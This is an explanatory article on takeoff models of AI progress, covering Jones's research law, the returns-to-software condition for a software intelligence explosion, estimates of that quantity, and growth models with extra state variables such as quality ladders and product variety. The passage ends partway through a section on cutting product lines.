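# Takeoff Models That Track Progress with More Than One State Variable

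## The standard model: one number for the state of knowledge

A takeoff model is a set of equations for how fast AI improves once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't include speeds or dates. Each better machine might find the next improvement faster than the last one did, or improvements might get harder to find so quickly that progress slows down. Researchers build takeoff models to work out which effect is stronger, by how much, and what they would have to measure today to tell.

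Anyone who builds such a model has to choose what to keep track of. To predict next year's balance in a savings account, for example, a bank needs today's balance, the interest rate and the coming deposits. It does not need to know whether the customer saved the money over thirty years or inherited it last week. The deposits are an input, and the balance is a state variable, which is a quantity that a model carries forward in time and needs, along with the inputs, to predict what happens next.

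The standard takeoff model has a single state variable, written A. Economists call it the knowledge stock and use it for the level of technology in an economy or an industry. For AI it usually means software efficiency, the amount of useful work you get from a given amount of computing power. If a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an equally good AI system, A has doubled.

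### Jones's law of motion

The equation for A comes from growth economics. Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, published it in 1995 to repair an earlier generation of models. In the models that Paul Romer and others wrote around 1990, the growth rate of A was proportional to the number of researchers. A growing population supplies more and more researchers, so incomes per person should have grown faster and faster. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that the twentieth century contradicts this. The repair was to let the productivity of research depend on existing knowledge in a more flexible way:

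dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A increases, R is the research input (in economics, the number of researchers), and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The model's behavior depends mainly on the two exponents.

λ describes stepping on toes, the loss from duplication when more people work in parallel. Two teams may find the same thing, or wait for each other. With λ = 0.6, a doubling of the research force raises the pace of discovery by a factor of 2^0.6, about 1.5. With λ = 1 there is no loss at all.

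β describes fishing-out, the rate at which further ideas get harder to find as A grows. Its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If the research force stays the same size, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^β. With β = 0.5, the growth rate falls by about 30% per doubling. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares research to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Jones used the pond for the severe case, β above 1, where a researcher's yearly addition to A shrinks even in absolute terms. Takeoff models use the fishing image for any β above 0, where equal percentage improvements get harder.

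Computer chips show how to estimate β from data. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, roughly twenty doublings, and that by the end it took 18 times as much research effort to keep up this pace. That is a little over four doublings of effort to offset twenty doublings of A, which gives a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. Jones estimates a β of about 3 for the US economy as a whole, so fishing-out is far more severe there.

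If research input R stays constant, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero. For A to grow at a steady exponential rate, R must also grow exponentially, just fast enough for R^λ to offset A^(−β). A then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of R. When A stands for software efficiency, this ratio is r, the returns to software research. If yearly research input grows at a steady rate, cumulative research input grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for every doubling of cumulative research input.

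### When AI does the research

In Jones's economy, people do the research, and better technology does not directly produce more researchers. Full automation changes that, because a more efficient AI system is a larger research force on the same chips. Forethought, a research organisation that has published much of the work on this question, illustrates the feedback with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after 2 months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs 6 papers from two researchers, which takes 3 months, and the third needs 18 papers from four researchers, which takes 4.5 months, so progress fizzles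 out. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into 8 months.

The general version needs one substitution. Write C for computing power and set R = C × A. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

and the growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ − β), as long as C stays constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ is smaller, it falls. So progress accelerates exactly when r = λ/β is above 1. This is the condition for a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with computing hardware and human staff fixed. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

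Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Then r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1) = 0.933 times as long as the last, about 7% less. Raise β to 0.75 and r drops to 0.8. Now each doubling takes 2^0.15 = 1.11 times as long, about 11% more. With a first doubling of 100 days, the two cases and the dividing line between them look like this:

| Days needed for | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
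|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second doubling | 93 | 100 | 111 |
| Third doubling | 87 | 100 | 123 |
| Tenth doubling | 54 | 100 | 255 |
| All ten doublings | 747 | 1,000 | 1,669 |

The case with r = 0.8 takes a little over twice as long as the accelerating case to complete ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement. The gap then widens without limit. With r = 1.2 the durations shrink by a constant factor, so even infinitely many of them add up to a finite sum, here about 1,490 days. By that date the case with r = 0.8 has completed a little over nine doublings, and its software is some 640 times as efficient as at the start. Progress can therefore be fast even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson give a similar example, in which the first doubling takes a month, r is 0.7, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

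The value of r determines whether doubling times shrink or grow, but how fast they change depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 1 and the same r of 1.2, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last instead of 7% less.

The step from R to C × A also hides a strong assumption, that more AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Software research consists partly of experiments, and experiments run on chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, therefore makes research input a mixture of the two, labour to the power α times computing power to the power 1 − α. With computing power constant, r becomes λα/β. Their median value for α is 0.5, and this alone would halve the r of the accelerating case above, from 1.2 to 0.6, and turn the explosion into a fizzle. (Their median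 for β is also lower, 0.25, which brings r back to 1.2.)

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the remaining possibilities. If AI labour can readily replace computing power, the simple condition for an explosion, λ > β, applies. If it cannot, and the scarcer of the two inputs sets the pace, an explosion requires β < 0, which means ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, even a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion. Nobody has settled which of these cases describes AI research.

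### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" covers more than one kind of growth, and the differences matter for what a model predicts. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sorts them with a simple device. Suppose the pace of improvement is any function of the current level, dA/dt = f(A). Then a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from today's level to infinity gives the total time A needs to become infinite:

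t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite and f stays positive as A increases, A reaches infinity at the date t*. If the integral diverges, A never reaches infinity, however fast it grows.

Exponential growth is the case f(A) = A. Every doubling takes the same time, and there are infinitely many of them, so the integral diverges. Hyperbolic growth is the case where f(A) is A to any power above 1. With f(A) = A², for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite. Ord retells a hyperbolic example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of doubling computer speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that half a year, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. In Jones's terms, this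 is λ = 1 and β = 0, with no duplication or fishing-out.

Double-exponential growth lies between the two. Ord's example is f(A) = A × log(A), where every squaring of A takes the same time. A goes from 10 to 100 in the same time as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. The growth rate rises exponentially, but the integral diverges, so A stays finite at every date.

The standard model excludes this middle case. Its f(A) is always a power of A, so growth is either hyperbolic or no faster than exponential, and even an exponent of 1.001 makes A reach infinity at a finite date. Ord considers the power function a convenience and offers a plausible alternative. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, then f(A) is proportional to A × log(A). Ord grants that only a narrow range of functions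 produces the middle case, and that a little fishing-out would move f(A) outside that range. The range is much wider in models that account for the time each round of improvement takes.

Rising growth rates are therefore weaker evidence that A will reach infinity in finite time than they seem. If some measure of AI grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, A would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. Whether the integral is finite depends on f at every level of A, and researchers can only measure f at the levels AI has already reached. An r above 1 at those levels is evidence for an explosion, but it doesn't firmly establish what happens at higher levels unless one trusts the power law. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The prediction is that a hyperbola fits for a while, perhaps over many orders of magnitude,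 until some limit takes over.

Ord also uses r, but for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. Ord's r is 1.1 in the accelerating case above, where λ/β is 1.2, and 0.85 in the fizzling case, where λ/β is 0.8. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable.

### What values of r the evidence supports

Because r relates the growth of software to the growth of research, researchers can estimate it before AI does any of the work. They compare how often efficiency has doubled with how often research effort has doubled. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on a study of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer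 chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson then add an allowance for improvements that efficiency figures miss, such as new capabilities, and reach a best guess of 1 to 4. With hardware fixed, they cut this to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power was growing quickly during past software progress and may have contributed to it.

Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows more capable models. Gains from work done after the main training run raise it to 4. Slower growth in computing power for experiments lowers it to 3, and the lack of ever-larger hardware on which to look for new ideas lowers it to 1.7. Allowing for returns to worsen before full automation leaves a median of 1.2. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

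Only the starting figure of 1.4 in this chain is an estimate of r from data, and its range includes values below 1. It also measures the efficiency of training image recognition systems, whereas the feedback loop depends on the efficiency of running AI researchers. The later steps are judgements, and several are about as large as the difference between an explosion and a fizzle. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. A more recent estimate, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adopts, has λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. That gives almost the same r of 1.4, but each doubling takes only 76% as long as the last.

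With these inputs, Davidson and Houlden simulate AI progress after full automation. Because software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware, they assume that r falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software hits its limit, which they place 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated systems. They find about a 60% chance that software improvements alone produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

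### Same A, same future

The ceiling makes the model more realistic without adding a state variable, because r in the simulation depends only on how far A has risen. Capabilities do not add one either, because Davidson and Houlden represent everything an AI can do as a single number, an "abstract scalar". They convert each new ability into the number of extra AI copies that would be equally useful.

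As with the savings account, future growth in this model doesn't depend on how the current level was reached. Two companies could have equal computing power, fully automated research and the same A of 1,000, even if one got there over ten years with thousands of people trying every kind of technique, and the other in one year with AI systems refining a single technique. The equation contains only A, C and three constants, which are all the same for both companies, so in the model both take the same time to complete their next doubling and each one after it.

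## When one number is not enough

In the standard model, the two companies with an A of 1,000 have the same future. But suppose the company that refined a single technique can still make quick gains from the many approaches it hasn't tried, while its rival made those gains years ago. Then the two will grow at different speeds from the same A, and a forecaster who knows only A will be wrong about at least one of them.

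A model needs a second state variable if two situations with the same total knowledge and the same inputs can have different futures. Otherwise the total is enough, however complicated the history. In the savings account example, the balance is no longer enough if the bank pays extra interest on money that has stayed for more than a year. Two customers with the same balance can then receive different interest, so the bank also has to track how much of each balance has been there that long.

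### Two fields with the same total

Take a technology with two fields, for instance the methods for training AI models and the code that runs the finished models. Let x₁ and x₂ be the levels of the fields, and let progress in each field equal the number of researchers working in it divided by its level:

dx₁/dt = R₁ / x₁ and dx₂/dt = R₂ / x₂

Each field on its own obeys Jones's law with λ = 1 and β = 2. Total knowledge is A = x₁ + x₂.

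The levels (8, 8) and (15, 1) both add up to 16. A researcher who works wherever progress is fastest gains 1/8 per year in the even situation and 1 per year in the uneven one, which is eight times as much. With a single researcher, the totals develop like this:

| Years | Total starting from (8, 8) | Total starting from (15, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 50 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
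| 112 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| 161 | 30.0 | 33.1 |

After 112 years the neglected field has caught up, and the levels are (15, 15). From then on both situations follow the same law, but the one that started from (8, 8) stays 49 years behind because it started with less research already done. Starting from zero, it takes 64 researcher-years to reach (8, 8) and 113 to reach (15, 1). Both totals are 16 despite this difference because work at a high level adds so little to the total. The total alone does not determine the two levels, but a modeller could replace them with any two numbers that do, such as the total and the cumulative research.

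With 1,000 researchers, catching up would take about six weeks. An outside observer would see a burst of progress and then a slowdown, even though the number of researchers stayed the same.

There is an important exception. If the fields start out level and researchers always work on whichever is lower, the situation (15, 1) never comes about. Both fields then stand at A/2, each has half of the researchers, and

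dA/dt = 2 × (R/2) / (A/2) = 2R / A

This is a one-number law with β = 2. With n fields, β = n, which is constant as long as no new fields open up. So a technology can have many fields and still need only one number, provided that the fields advance together. This requires researchers who can move freely to wherever progress is fastest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) objects to one-number models partly because AI may be able to reach only the easier ideas.

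### Kortum's random search

One number can also be enough when nobody directs research toward particular products. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), a working paper whose final version was published in 1997, shows how. It describes an economy that makes many products. Each researcher has ideas at a constant average rate. Every idea concerns a randomly chosen product and has a random quality, drawn from a distribution that never changes. An idea replaces the best existing technique for its product if it is better, and is otherwise useless.

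Improvements become rarer as ideas pile up. After n ideas for a product, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is an improvement is 1/n. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) compares this to temperature records, where the chance that the Kth day sets a record is 1/K. On average, about five of the first 100 ideas for a product are improvements when they arrive, and only about two of the next 900.

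The size of the improvements depends on the distribution of idea quality. Kortum wanted a steady flow of improvements to produce steady growth, which requires each improvement to raise quality by the same percentage on average, however good the existing technique is. He showed that only Pareto distributions meet this requirement. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea has a quality above z is z^(−β), so the best of K ideas has a quality of roughly K^(1/β), apart from luck. With β = 3, quality is about 10 after 1,000 ideas per product and about 20 after 8,000.

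Turning this around, K is A^β. Since K increases by one with every idea, A^β rises at the rate R, the number of researchers per product (with one idea per researcher and unit of time). Therefore

dA/dt = (1/β) × R × A^(1 − β)

which is Jones's law with λ = 1. Fishing-out now has an explanation. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas thin out towards the top of the distribution.

The products in this economy can be at very different levels, because some have had better luck than others. One number is still enough because ideas land on products at random. K therefore determines what share of products have had no ideas, one idea, two ideas and so on, and how good the best ones tend to be. Two economies with the same K have the same spread of levels, no matter when their researchers did the work. Kortum acknowledged that researchers might well prefer products on which others have made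 little progress, which his assumption of random assignment rules out. If some outside event did leave two economies with the same average level but a different spread, they would grow at different speeds, just as the two situations in the two-field example do.

Other versions of the model change the law of motion but keep the same number of state variables. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, shows that growth fades to zero with a constant number of researchers, because they keep drawing ideas from the same distribution while the best technique improves. If the worst possible new idea is instead always a fixed fraction as good as today's best technique, constant research produces constant growth, which corresponds to β = 0. In the 1997 version, research can also improve the distribution.

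Jones was uneasy about having to assume a Pareto distribution. With a thinner-tailed distribution, such as the exponential, the best of K ideas grows only with the logarithm of K, so an exponentially growing number of ideas does not produce exponential growth. He instead treats ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow more than a million, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the logarithm of the number of recipes. If researchers work through the combinations of an exponentially growing number of ingredients, the best recipe improves exponentially even with thin tails. The model again has a single state variable, the number of ingredients.

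In all these versions, no idea is near any other, so finding a good one doesn't help locate the next. Cunningham and Shetty describe research as a search across a bumpy landscape and point out that the searcher's current height is usually not enough to determine their position. They count Kortum's landscape as a degenerate exception.

### Knowledge as a set of answers

*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) models questions as points on a line. Each question has one answer, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. In the paper's example, proteins with similar amino-acid sequences usually have similar shapes, so each shape that biologists work out helps them predict others. The state of knowledge is the set of questions that researchers have already answered, with the answers.

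The model assumes that the answers follow a Brownian path, a random curve on which uncertainty grows with distance from the known answers. If a question lies beyond the outermost known answer, the variance of the best guess equals the distance d to that answer. In a gap of length X between two known answers, the variance is d(X − d)/X, which is highest in the middle. Society acts on a guess if its variance is below a tolerance q, and gains 1 − variance/q. The value of knowledge is the sum of these gains over all questions.

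A researcher can extend knowledge beyond the frontier or fill in a gap. Extending it by a distance d of up to 4q adds d − d²/(6q). The gain is largest at a distance of 3q, where it is 1.5q, because a shorter step covers fewer new questions and a longer one leaves poor guesses about the questions in between. Filling a gap of length X, up to 4q, at its midpoint adds X²/(12q), so filling a short gap adds little. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) puts the turning point at a gap of about 4.34q, beyond which filling the gap adds more than extending the frontier.

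Neither the number of answers nor their total value is enough to predict the best next discovery in this model. Suppose that q = 1 and researchers have answered exactly two questions, either 1.56 apart or 6 apart. By Carnehl and Schneider's formulas, both pairs of answers are worth 2.15. In the narrow case, the best next discovery extends the frontier and adds 1.5. In the wide case, it fills the middle of the gap and adds 1.85. The difference depends on the length of the gap.

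But such wide gaps may never appear. Carnehl and Schneider prove that if research starts from a single answer, and each researcher cares only about the immediate value of their own discovery, everyone extends the frontier by the same distance, somewhere between 2q and 3q. All gaps are then equally long and too short to be worth filling, so the number of steps is enough to describe the answers. Even in this case, a researcher can fail to find an answer that is far from what they expected. In the model, later researchers don't learn of the failure, so they repeat the same search and fail too. Progress stops, although the set of answers hasn't changed.

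Carnehl and Schneider show that a patient funder sometimes gains from deliberately creating a wide gap. The funder orders a "moonshot", a discovery more than 3q beyond the frontier, so that later researchers can fill in the space. Gans objects that this is never worthwhile when research is free. In his example, with q = 1 and three periods that count equally, three steps of 3 produce a total of 9, while a jump of about 6.2 followed by filling in and another step produces 8.64. The two papers agree that the difference comes from the cost of research. For the same chance of success, a search in the middle of a gap of 6 costs half as much as one at a distance of 3 beyond the frontier, because the variance is 1.5 instead of 3. With a moonshot, the funder gives up value now to make later research cheaper and more reliable, which is worthwhile only if research costs are neither very low nor very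 high.

### More variables, same state

A takeoff model can contain many variables but only one state variable. Labour and computing power are the variables most often mistaken for additional state variables. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) merges human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into one research input to calibrate its model. This in effect assumes that all three interact with existing knowledge in the same way, and it allows data on human research to stand in for data on AI research. Keeping the three separate would make the inputs more detailed, but A would still be the only state variable.

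Computing power can be an input or a state variable. If a forecast supplies the number of chips for each year, chips are an input, like the deposits into the savings account. If the model calculates next year's chips from this year's chips and AI revenue, chips are a state variable. The version of Cunningham and colleagues' model with economic feedback has five state variables: software efficiency, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers.

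A model can include several abilities and still have only one state variable, if all the abilities depend on a single stock. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a narrow ability to improve algorithms from a broad ability to do economically useful work, and the narrow one can accelerate while the broad one lags. But both depend only on the stock A, so two companies with the same A always have the same narrow and broad abilities.

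Cunningham and colleagues also consider a case that does need two numbers once both parts can change. Suppose that an AI system depends on two algorithms whose compute requirements add up, so that overall efficiency is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. A is 1 in a balanced case where both efficiencies are 2, and also in a lopsided case where A₁ is 1.1 and A₂ is 11. If AI research then doubles A₂ and leaves A₁ unchanged, A rises by 33% in the balanced case and by 5% in the lopsided one. Even a perfect second algorithm would raise A only to 2 in the balanced case and to 1.1 in the lopsided one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the part it is good at until the other part accounts for most of the compute.

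### Three meanings of depth

Much of the literature on research calls some fields deeper than others, but "depth" can mean three different quantities. One is the level reached on a line, which is a single product or technology that research can improve step by step. For computer chips, this level is the roughly twenty doublings in transistor count up to 2010, regardless of how many doublings remain.

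Depth can also mean the share of a field that research has used up. Twenty doublings would be two-thirds of the field if physics allowed thirty in all, but only a tenth if it allowed two hundred. Measuring depth this way requires knowing the size of the field as well as how far research has got.

In the third sense, depth is the difficulty of an individual idea, whether or not anyone has found it. Cunningham and Shetty represent it as the height at which an apple hangs on a tree, and an AI system with reach h can pick only the apples up to that height. Such a system would have very different prospects in two fields that were both half used up if one had only hard ideas left and the other had an even mix of easy and hard ones. The level of a field would reveal the difficulty of its next idea only if researchers always found the easiest ideas first.

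The choice of meaning affects how much a model has to track. A model of levels tracks one number per line. A model of shares tracks one number per field, plus a constant for the field's size. A model of difficulty tracks the number of remaining ideas at every height, which is a whole curve unless the modeller simplifies it. Carnehl and Schneider use "deepening" differently, to mean filling a gap between two known answers, which makes knowledge denser.

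### The case for staying with one number

Extra state variables need extra parameters, and the data for estimating them are poor. Jones's law has three constants. A two-field model also needs the starting level of each field, a rule for how the fields combine, and a rule for how researchers divide their time. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, economic feedback adds five elasticities (the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%). Even for the simpler version, they found no public data on how much AI companies spend on the computing power that runs their AI researchers. A model with several guessed parameters can easily forecast worse than one with a few measured ones.

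A one-number model can also reproduce long-run trends that look puzzling at first. Kortum observed that the number of research scientists and engineers in US industry had grown enormously since the late 1950s, while productivity rose fairly steadily and Americans applied for about as many patents each year as before. In his model, the flow of patents is proportional to R/K. When research grows at a steady rate, K eventually grows at the same rate, so the flow of patents stays constant. Each patent is a constant percentage improvement on average, so productivity grows steadily.

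With parameters that match the growth of research and productivity, and moderate discounting of the future, Kortum's model predicts more research spending than there was. With parameters from econometric studies, it gets the spending about right, but research then explains only 10–20% of productivity growth. Jones cites evidence that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which favours his recipe model over Kortum's model of Pareto draws. Both models have only one state variable, so none of this is evidence for adding a second.

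The trends are weaker evidence about automated research, which may divide its effort differently. In the two-field example, suppose that people kept the fields at equal levels up to (8, 8), and that AI systems able to work only in the first field then replace them. A one-number model fitted to the past predicts a gain of 2/A per researcher. This is correct at A = 16, where the gain is 1/8. By A = 24 the first field has reached level 16, and the true gain is 1/16 while the model predicts 1/12. At A = 80 the true gain is 1/72 and the prediction is 1/40. Nobody could have found this error using data from before automation, because the two fields had always been at the same level.

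## Quality ladders and product variety

In the two-field example, the number of fields never changes. Researchers can also open new fields by starting new products instead of improving existing ones. Growth economists began to model this choice in the 1990s to explain why a growing number of researchers had not made growth accelerate. Jones's answer was that ideas get harder to find. The rival answer is that ideas are as easy to find as ever, but researchers spread out over more and more products. Both answers fit the steady growth of the twentieth century, but they lead to very different forecasts for a world in which AI systems do the research.

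### Better products and more products

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992) and Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman (1991) modelled research as climbing a quality ladder, in which every product comes in a series of versions, each better than the last by the same percentage. As *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) summarises, the chance of reaching the next version is proportional to the research labour on that product. The firm that succeeds displaces the previous leader and earns a monopoly profit until another firm displaces it.

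Suppose each step improves a product by 20%, and 100 researchers have an 11% chance per year of reaching the next one. A step then takes about nine years on average, and quality grows by about 2% a year, because 0.11 × ln 1.2 = 0.02. With 200 researchers, the chance is 22% and growth is 4%. Each product improves in random jumps, but average quality across thousands of products grows smoothly.

The hundredth step up a quality ladder takes as much research as the first, because rivals can study the best version and start from there. In Jones's law, λ is 1 and β is 0 here. If every product has the same number of researchers, one that is ten steps behind improves by the same percentage per year as one that is ten steps ahead. The spread between products therefore has no effect on growth, and the average quality Q is enough to describe all the ladders. In the two-field example, by contrast, the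 neglected field progressed much faster.

In Romer's 1990 model, research adds new products and leaves the old ones unchanged. More variety raises output because each input has diminishing returns. The textbook chapter *Product Variety* (2008) gives the equation, in which a quantity x of one input contributes x^α to output, with α between 0 and 1. If α = 0.5, 100 units of a single input contribute 10, while the same 100 units split into 25 of each of four inputs contribute 4 × 5 = 20.

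In Romer's model every inventor can draw on all existing designs, so the number of products M grows according to

dM/dt = δ × M × R

and its growth rate is δ × R. The two pictures look different, but Taylor, in *Quality ladders and Ricardian Trade*, notes that Grossman and Helpman showed them to have identical reduced forms, meaning that the same equations are left once the modeller has solved out the details. Each has a single state variable, Q or M, and each predicts that twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. Economists call this prediction the scale effect, and it is the one that Jones had found the twentieth century to contradict.

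### Lines and quality together

Between 1998 and 1999 Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Howitt, and the pair Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson published models that contain both kinds of research. Each product is now a line, and research can either improve an existing line or open a new one. The models differ in detail but share a formula for income, which Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, state in a convenient form. Income per person is proportional to

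M^(1/(θ − 1)) × Q

where θ is the elasticity of substitution between products. An elasticity of 4, the value Aghion and colleagues use, means that when one product becomes 1% dearer relative to the others, people buy about 4% less of it relative to the others. The exponent is then 1/3. Twice as many lines raise income by a factor of 2^(1/3) = 1.26, and it takes eight times as many to double it. If θ were 11, products would be such close substitutes that doubling their number would add only 7%.

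Quality grows as on the ladder, except that researchers now have to divide themselves among the lines:

growth rate of Q = δ × R / M

The number of product lines, M, qualifies as a second state variable because today's income and the number of researchers are not enough to tell which of two economies will be richer in ten years. Suppose two economies have 100,000 researchers each. One has 1,000 product lines. The other has 2,000, with an average quality 21% lower, so both have the same income. The first economy has 100 researchers per line, and its quality grows by 2% a year. The second has 50 per line, and its quality grows by 1% a year.

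### Why a larger population adds lines

The combined models remove the scale effect because M grows with the population. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who in the 1930s collected cases of inventors solving the same problem in many ways at about the same time. Gilfillan found eighteen radically different methods of contraception in a single book. Young suggested that a larger market leads to more parallel solutions rather than faster improvement of any one of them.

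In his argument, a firm pays the same cost to design and set up a product however many customers there are. If the population doubles, each existing product sells twice as much and earns more than its set-up cost, which attracts new firms. A new firm earns more by introducing its own product than by copying an existing one, because two sellers of the same product would compete away part of the profit. Firms therefore keep adding products until the number of customers per product returns to its original level. Each firm then has a market of the same size as before, and so the same incentive to spend on research.

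The table shows an economy with a million people, a tenth of them researchers, as its population doubles. The last column shows what would happen if nobody could open a new product line.

| | Before | After, with new lines | After, with no new lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Researchers | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Lines | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
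| Researchers per line | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| One-time rise in income per person | | 26% | none |
| Growth of quality per year | 2% | 2% | 4% |

If total research doubles, growth stays at 2%, and the only lasting result is a one-time gain that leaves everyone 26% richer than they would have been. If the population keeps growing, these gains recur. With 1% more people each year, there are 1% more product lines, which adds a third of a percentage point to yearly growth, but the growth rate remains constant.

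Anything else that enlarges the market also increases product variety without changing the growth rate. Young's main example is free trade between two identical countries, which doubles the number of products available in both and leaves their growth rates unchanged. A subsidy that pays a fixed share of every firm's research costs also only adds product lines. A subsidy that rises with the size of a firm's product improvement does raise growth, because it makes the firm want to do more research on its existing line.

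M is not yet a state variable in Young's version. His firms pay the set-up cost again in every period, so the number of lines adjusts immediately to what the population can support, and a forecaster could calculate M from the population alone. He notes that if firms paid only once, the state of the economy would consist of the number and quality of the products introduced in every earlier period. In a simple intermediate case, lines last and new ones take time to open. Suppose that the population and the research force double overnight, and that each year firms close about a tenth of the gap between the actual number of lines and the number the new population supports. Quality growth jumps from 2% to 4%, falls to about 2.5% after ten years, and eventually returns to 2%. The temporary rise in growth leaves quality permanently about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, in addition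 to the 26% gain from variety.

As in the two-field example, a burst of progress gives way to a slowdown. Ideas do not get harder to find in this model, though the slowdown could easily be mistaken for evidence that they do. A sudden supply of AI researchers would be a shock of this kind.

### How exact the cancellation has to be

The result depends on M growing in exact proportion to the population. Jones tested this assumption by letting M be proportional to L^κ, where L is the population and κ can be any number. Researchers per line are then proportional to L^(1 − κ). With κ = 0.9, a tenfold larger population has 26% more researchers on each line, and quality growth rises from 2% to 2.5%. The scale effect returns, though it is weaker than in the models of 1990, and growth eventually explodes. With κ = 1.1, the same increase in population reduces researchers per line by 21%, and quality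 growth drops to 1.6%. In the long run quality growth approaches zero, leaving only the contribution of variety.

The quality ladder also requires an exact value, β = 0. If β is even slightly above 0 within a line, a constant number of researchers per line can't keep quality growing at a constant rate, and long-run growth depends on population growth again, as in Jones's own model. The combined models therefore need both κ = 1 and β = 0. Jones concluded that only measurements could determine which class of model describes the economy. He also pointed out that the phrase "growth without scale effects" in several of the papers' titles is misleading, because a larger population still makes everybody richer, though it doesn't make growth faster.

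The first value, κ = 1, has some support. Firms enter until profits match set-up costs, which keeps κ at 1 as long as set-up costs stay constant in terms of labour. Aghion and colleagues cite Christopher Laincz and Peretto, who found that the number of US firms has risen with the population while research workers per firm have stayed roughly constant. They also cite evidence from Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li that the cost of entering a market rises as the economy grows. The second value is harder to defend, because Nicholas Bloom, Jones and co-authors found research productivity falling within individual products and firms.

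Young didn't regard the exact cancellation as typical. It follows from his assumption that buyers' response to quality doesn't depend on how many products there are. If buyers respond less to quality when they have more products to choose from, firms improve their products less, and a larger economy grows more slowly than a smaller one. If existing products make new ones cheaper to design, as in Romer's model, the number of products grows faster in a larger population, and the scale effect returns through product variety.

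### The gain from cutting lines

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, raised a different objection in a 2025 working paper, which he summarised in the post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. "Second-wave" is his name for the models of Young, Peretto and the others. He started from Davidson's observation that one of Peretto's later models predicts hyperbolic growth for most parameter values if the range of products and total research are both held fixed. Trammell found that the problem affects almost all second-wave models and is more severe than Davidson had noticed.

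The objection uses only the two equations above. In these models, growth stays steady because extra researchers go to new lines, and it would have sped up had they stayed on the old ones. Closing some lines now and moving their researchers to the rest would therefore also speed up growth. Halving the number of lines lowers income by 21%, because 0.5^(1/3) = 0.79. But each remaining line has twice as many researchers, so quality grows by 4% a year instead of 2%. Income catches up with its old path after about 12 years, and after 50 years it is more than twice as high as it would have been.

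Deeper cuts pay off sooner:

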